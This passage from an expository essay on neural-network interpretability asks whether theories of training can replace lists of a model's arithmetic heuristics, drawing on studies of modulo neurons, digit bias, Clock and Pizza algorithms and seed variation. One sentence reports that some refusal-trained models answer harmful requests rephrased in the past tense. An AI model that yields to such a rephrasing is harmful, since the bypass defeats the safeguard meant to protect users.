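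They trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, altered in a different way each time. The scores below are for remainders after division by 10, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Change to the training text | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77.2 |
| Passages cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in each passage | 45.0 |
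| Passages cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged with those from another passage | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | About 0 |

The periodic pattern survived all of these changes, including the last, so number frequency is enough to produce it. But remainders become readable only if the network also learns from the words and other numbers that appear near each number. This differs from Lebiere's model of human arithmetic, where the frequency of each problem is the main factor.

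The network's design also matters. The LSTM, an older kind of network, scored near chance on the same text until Fu and colleagues added connections that let information skip layers.

*Convergent Evolution* also partly predicts which modulo heuristics form. With unaltered text, the scores were 96.1 for remainders after division by 2, 63.5 for 5 and 34.9 for 4, but near chance for 3, 7 and 9. Nikankin and colleagues nevertheless found neurons that met their criterion for larger divisors such as 7 and 13. Some of these neurons may instead detect specific results. Most results of whole-number division are small, so a neuron that detects a result of 4 would also meet the criterion for detecting numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 13.

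#### Tokens and number systems

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser split each into groups of three. If the last groups of the two numbers are 600 and 700, the network has to write 300 and carry 1, which is addition on a dial of 1,000. Because 1,000 is a product of twos and fives, smaller dials of 2, 5 and 10 fit into it, and the networks learned all three almost perfectly. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the network did not have to use dials, and what it learned varied with the training method and the random starting weights.

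Networks that added in base 15 learned remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which has no two coprime factors greater than 1, the scores stayed at chance. These experiments could test cause and effect by changing the base, which was not possible in the study of Pythia's checkpoints.

How training builds the dials is clearest in a much simpler case, two-layer networks that add on a single dial. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of these networks. It attributes the periods they learn to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some periods a head start. Nobody has extended that proof to a language model.

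### Frequency and the errors it causes

Razeghi and colleagues found that language models do better on numerical problems whose numbers are common in their training text, but this correlation does not show what the models learned from those numbers. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) later looked for a mechanism. In many collections of numbers, the chance that a number begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 but under 5% for 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar bias towards small digits in a large training corpus.

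Shao and colleagues then gave six models problems whose answers contained every digit equally often, and the models still wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B, the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was even more likely to be small. The researchers traced the bias to neurons in the last layers. Removing a few of these neurons corrected some of the errors, which shows that they contribute to the errors. However, the researchers did not train a model on text with evenly distributed digits, so they did not show that the corpus produced these neurons.

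Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, though on comparisons instead of arithmetic. They trained small language models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can choose the country it has seen more often, choose by position in the question, or compare the areas. The first heuristic is a reasonable guess, since larger countries tend to be mentioned more often.

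The methods that dominated during training depended on how much of the text consisted of worked comparisons:

| Share of worked comparisons | Methods, in order |
| --- | --- |
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then correct comparison |
| 1% | Frequency, then correct comparison |

When Chan and colleagues made all countries about equally common, the frequency phase became much weaker and the correct method appeared sooner. The phases came in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared for every task and model size. Chan and colleagues' experiment is a rare case in which changing the training data changed which heuristics a language model used. As in the work on competing strategies in small transformers, the researchers had to name the candidate methods in advance.

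#### Which sums go wrong

For long sums, digit position seems to matter more than how common the numbers are. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that leading 2025 models did worse as numbers got longer, and that most of their errors were of two kinds. In a *misalignment*, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. In a *close carry* error, it carries when two digits add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10. Together, these made up 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

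Misalignments often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, which would make sense if they depend on how the tokeniser groups the digits. Errors on close carries are more or less independent, so if each carry has a 1% chance of error, a sum with 20 of them will be right about 82% of the time (.99²⁰). Errors at 9 and 10 would also be expected if a model used a rough estimate to determine whether to carry, like the approximate path in Claude, but the study did not test this by examining the models' internals.

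In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that imprecise number embeddings explain a large portion of models' errors in elementary arithmetic. Bringing the embeddings closer to the regular wave pattern reduced those errors. Fu and colleagues' remainder scores alone do not establish this link between the precision of the embeddings and arithmetic errors.

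### Which parts of a generative account exist

| What needs explaining | What researchers can explain | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detectors for remainders | Text, tokens and base ten favour 2, 5 and 10 | The step from embeddings to particular neurons |
| Detectors for ranges | They may be coarse readings of a large dial | Why they have the widths and positions they do |
| Timing | Heuristics grow gradually in Pythia | The first 23,000 steps, and any effect of the order of the training data |
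| Strength of each heuristic | Very little | A way to calculate it from the training data |
| Errors | Carries, digit groups and imprecise embeddings all play a part | A prediction of which wrong answer a given sum will get |

The last two gaps are the largest. UMA, the model of children's arithmetic, takes a sequence of textbook problems and calculates how often each wrong answer occurs. No comparable calculation derives a language model's addition heuristics from its training text.

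The first gap looks easier to close. Fu and colleagues' base-15 networks have readable remainders for division by 3 and 5, but there is no reason to expect them for division by 2. If embeddings determine which heuristics form, the neurons in those networks should detect multiples of 3 and 5, and few should detect even numbers.

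## Can an account of training replace a list of a network's heuristics?

Researchers cannot yet calculate a language model's arithmetic heuristics from its training text. If a theory of training made that possible, they might no longer need to list the heuristics. The main reason to hope for this is that the training process is much simpler than the network it produces.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made an early version of this argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* In fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers currently understand such networks best through their architecture, learning rule and *loss function* (the quantity that training reduces),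 all of which can be written down briefly. They recommend the same approach to neuroscientists, who could ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

### How much shorter is the short description?

In arithmetic, an account of training can be much shorter than a list of the strategies children use. For the 100 additions from 0+0 to 9+9, a table of how often children use each of three strategies at each of 12 ages would have 3,600 entries. Lebiere's simulation replaces such a table with a few rules, a handful of parameters and the frequency of each of the 100 problems. If frequency falls evenly from the smallest problem to the largest, a single ratio can replace those 100 frequencies.

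The short description also covers cases that are missing from the table. With the values used earlier to illustrate ACT-R's equations, tripling a school's practice on 9+8 would raise the chance of retrieving the answer after one year from 11% to 91%. A table of frequencies from other schools could not provide that figure.

The saving shrinks or disappears if the training data count as part of the description. Braithwaite and Siegler's model of children's arithmetic needs a sequence of 3,222 textbook problems, which is almost as long as the table. Fu and colleagues trained language models with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens, or about 33 tokens per weight. Lillicrap and Kording concede this point, writing that a person could hear a description of every training image and still not grasp the collection as a whole.

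An account of training can still be short if only a few properties of the data matter. Cagnetta and Christensen, for example, used the number of urns and colours, without listing the draws, to predict when a small transformer would start to memorise. It is not yet known whether the text that shapes a language model's arithmetic can be summarised this way.

Complicated data are a problem for lists too. Lillicrap and Kording point out that three rules make a tic-tac-toe player unbeatable, though the game can be played in 255,168 ways, but that nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Networks that classify photographs cannot easily be reduced below about 100,000 parameters. If a network performs well because it has learned a great many irregular facts, any list short enough to read will leave most of them out. Arithmetic may be easier, since a short rule generates every correct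 sum, but a language model's heuristics also reflect how people happen to write numbers.

### Short descriptions and usable ones

The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can work out that move just by reading them. A training recipe can have the same defect. If the only way to find out which heuristics it produces is to train a network and look inside, somebody still has to make the list, and the recipe has not replaced it.

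Lebiere's equations are useful because people can reason from them as well as run them in a simulation. For example, people can work out from the equations alone how much longer a rarer problem takes to master.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set a similar standard for a science of AI. They want researchers to be able to predict a property of a network before training ends, then to correct training that is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. They do not consider these abilities sufficient, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why the curve or the recipe worked.

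By this standard, progress is uneven. Researchers can predict a language model's overall error from its size and the computing power used to train it, but they cannot reliably predict which passages it will memorise. They have tried to forecast this from smaller models and from partly trained copies of the same model. The partly trained copies gave better forecasts, but neither method was good enough. Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that models absorb new passages most readily when they are 10–20% of the way through training, a pattern that the training recipe does not make obvious.

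Some results allow prediction without a full training run. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies a task that a transformer can solve during training by a general method or by a shortcut that relies on position. Both give perfect training accuracy, but the shortcut fails when the positions change. The paper proves that a simple transformer avoids the shortcut if its training data are diverse enough, and that the required diversity increases with the number of items that can trigger the response. Someone could use this result to choose the data before training begins.

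The theory in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes training at the level of single neurons. Its main example is a network of 512 neurons that adds numbers on a dial of 23. By the end of training, each neuron responds to the numbers in a wave that repeats between 1 and 11 times around the dial. The random starting weights contain a little of all 11 frequencies, but one eventually dominates in each neuron. Within a neuron, a frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are better aligned.

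*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves this for a simplified network with small starting weights. A researcher who has those weights can often tell which frequency will dominate a neuron without training the network, especially if one frequency leads in both strength and alignment. This is the best example so far of a generative account that replaces a list. But each neuron has 46 starting weights, so predicting the dominant frequency in all 512 neurons requires 23,552 numbers. Without them, the theory predicts only that about 47 neurons will settle on each frequency.

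### Two algorithms for one task

A theory that predicts a network's methods from its training would be less useful if very similar training could produce quite different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported an example in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small transformers to add pairs of numbers on a dial with 59 positions, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. They found two main algorithms among the networks that answered every test problem correctly.

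Both place the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock face, where 10+3 is 1, they work as follows:

- **Clock** adds the angles, as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of language models. Here 300° for 10 plus 90° for 3 makes a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1.
- **Pizza** finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is on a line through the centre at 15°. The halfway points for 0+1 and 6+7 are on the same line, as are those for all other pairs that add up to 1, so the line identifies the answer.

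Pizza, unlike Clock, has trouble with opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3 or 10 and 4, because their halfway point is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

The weakness also makes Pizza detectable from a network's outputs, because a Pizza network's confidence in the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues devised a score between 0 and 1 that is low when this dependence is strong. The network they identified as Pizza scored .17, and the one they identified as Clock scored .85. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the first network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

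To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the *attention rate*, which sets how much ordinary attention is mixed with attention that is the same for every input. Networks with a low rate mostly learned Pizza, and those with a high rate mostly learned Clock. In wider networks, the switch from Pizza to Clock happened at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues explain these results by the operations each algorithm needs. Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can easily calculate.

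This is weaker evidence against generative accounts than it first appears. A theory of training could include attention and width, since both are part of the training setup and the experiments show how they affect which algorithm a network learns. But chance also plays a part. With ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, the researchers found a Pizza network after several tries.

The two algorithms also do not cover most of the networks. Among networks that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used similar methods.

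#### Perhaps only one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza networks work differently. They grouped neurons that respond to the same frequency and analysed each group as a whole, in hundreds of trained networks and in the two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the first layer of neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in a flat disc, as Pizza requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a true Clock is possible in theory but does not develop in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both as versions of one method, which narrows down the answer by combining several approximate remainders.

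The networks could share a general method and still differ in how strongly their confidence depends on the distance between the numbers. A list should then have one entry or two, depending on how much detail it is meant to capture. We also have to choose how much detail a theory of training should predict, and predicting the general method is much easier than predicting what every neuron will do.

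### The same recipe with a different seed

The clearest evidence that a training recipe does not determine the result comes from networks that differ only in their *random seed*, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb. The two rules produce different questions from a sentence such as "The unicorn that can sing does move", where the correct rule moves "does" and the other moves "can".

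They trained 80 networks for each combination of size and training text. With six layers and text that mostly favoured the correct rule, most networks scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different answers, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. Even when all the relevant text favoured the correct rule, some networks learned the wrong one.

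Zhao and colleagues found a similar split among networks trained to add. They trained 200 transformers of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, one cluster of networks did well and another did badly. The probability of success rose gradually with size, although a researcher who trained only one network of each size might see a sudden jump. Newell's warning against averaging over methods applies here too, since an average of 50% may describe none of the networks.

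Such a split does not always show up in ordinary measures of training. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a language model with random weights, then trained it further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the material was multiple-choice, some of the 80 versions learned to answer in the required format and others did not, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster.

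Full language models also show some of this variation. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, each trained with ten seeds. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded, but at different points in training. Models succeeded when certain attention heads learned to attend to the right earlier items. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those attention patterns into the last checkpoint before a model succeeded, that checkpoint gained most of the ability.

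Other features vary much less. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced these additional training runs, found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), attention heads that look back to the previous token begin to form after about 1,000 steps in the smallest Pythia model, whatever the seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four small models shared the same large-scale organisation but differed in detail. A theory could therefore predict the broad order of development for every run, but for some heuristics it could predict only the probability that a run will produce them.

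#### Lists vary too

Researchers who inspect the same finished network do not always arrive at the same list either. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool that separates a network's activity into features for researchers to label, and it has to be trained too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained sparse autoencoders with new random seeds. In a small autoencoder, 470 of 512 features (91.8%) had a match in the retrained version, compared with 17,856 of 32,768 (54.5%) in a large one.

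Programs that search for circuits have a similar problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) changed only the order in which one program examined the attention heads within each layer, and the program found substantially different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a network can have several valid circuits for a task, and each circuit can have several valid interpretations. An accurate list may therefore be one of several. Researchers can at least check a list's entries by intervening on the network.

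### Studying the history or the finished network

Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote both Zhao and colleagues' study and Biderman and colleagues' paper, is a prominent advocate of explaining networks through their training. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she compares researchers who study only finished networks with people who explained animals without evolution. Someone who sees only the final network may invent a purpose for a feature that, like the human tailbone, is left over from an earlier stage, or that is a side effect of something else.

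Her best example, from Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), concerns networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, and seem essential for recognising it. But the networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from developing. A list that included a "cat neuron" would describe the neuron's activity correctly but overstate its importance.

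Zhong and colleagues found extra circles in their Pizza networks. These circles helped with opposite numbers and may be another leftover. In a network trained for 600 passes through the data, removing one of them lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In a fully trained network, where the circles were still plainly visible, removing all of them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

Saphra does not claim that a network's history is sufficient. She writes that causal claims require interventions and that researchers can establish some simple facts, such as which inputs activate a neuron, from the final network alone. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* also treats the two approaches as compatible. Researchers can study training to explain it or to decide between explanations of the finished model.

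The case for inspection is that people use a particular network and need to know how it behaves. Even if most networks trained in the same way learn the correct rule for questions, theirs may not have learned it. The training history is also often unavailable. Saphra notes that companies rarely release model checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

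*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) shows that inspection can answer this kind of question. It compared many small networks trained on the same tasks, including forming English questions. Certain attention patterns on familiar examples predicted which rule a network would apply to unfamiliar ones. Some of these patterns were useful predictors even though switching them off suggested that they worked against the behaviour they predicted. The researchers could find these predictors only by comparing many training runs, so the inspection also depended on variation in training.

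### Three uses of a list

Whether a generative account can replace a list depends on what the list is for. People may want to predict a particular answer, change a particular behaviour, or make sure a network has no dangerous heuristics.

#### Predicting an answer

The simplest way to find out a network's answer to a given problem is to run the network. Predictions are more useful for kinds of input that nobody has tried. For these, a generative account gives a probability, which inspecting the network can refine. Similarly, Braithwaite and Siegler's model of children predicts how many pupils will make a given error, but predicting what one pupil will write requires information about that pupil.

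A list of heuristics does not guarantee good predictions either. Nikankin and colleagues tried to predict Llama3-8B's mistakes from their list of its heuristics, but the predictions were not very accurate. A theory that predicted the strength of each heuristic might do better.

#### Changing a behaviour

Someone who wants to correct an existing network has to know which parts to change. A list of the network's heuristics can identify those parts, but a theory of training alone does not. For example, Shao and colleagues removed a few neurons, which corrected some of the errors caused by a preference for small digits.

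Biderman and colleagues warn that repairs after training are often superficial. Some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it if the user rephrases it in the past tense. Changing the training data may remove the cause of the problem, as when Chan and colleagues weakened a frequency heuristic by making all countries about equally common in the text. But the developer then has to train the network again, and the new data may change other behaviours too.

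Current theories are also of little help in calculating how much to change the training data. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in a profession as often as they actually work in it. According to Biderman and colleagues, using that proportion in the training images is not enough, and no known training method reliably produces the desired result. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' question task, more of the right text made the correct rule more likely but did not guarantee it.

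#### Ruling out a dangerous heuristic

A list of heuristics can show that a heuristic is absent only if the list is complete. Nikankin and colleagues' program classified 91% of 3,200 important neurons, which leaves nearly 300 unexplained. They had selected the 3,200 for their effect on ordinary arithmetic problems, so a neuron that matters only when the prompt contains a rare phrase would probably not have been among them.

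Repeated training can't rule out a heuristic either. A heuristic that develops in 3% of networks has about a 9% chance of appearing in none of 80 trained networks, and nobody trains a leading language model 80 times. A proof could exclude a heuristic, as *From Shortcut to Induction Head* does for its positional shortcut, but only for networks and data that satisfy the proof's assumptions. That paper covers a far simpler case than a language model trained on ordinary text.

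An account of how training produces heuristics can help researchers predict where to look for a heuristic and how common it should be. For example, if the training text supports two rules equally well, researchers should test the network on cases where the rules disagree.

The chance that a network contains a heuristic after passing an inspection also depends on how often training produces that heuristic. Suppose an inspection finds a certain heuristic 90% of the time when it is present and never reports it when it is absent. If training produces the heuristic in 20% of networks, a network that passes still has a 2.4% chance of containing it. If training produces it in 1% of networks, the chance is 0.1%. Only a theory of training or many repeated training runs could establish how common the heuristic is. For a heuristic that nobody has thought to look for, neither its frequency nor the inspection's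 success rate is known.
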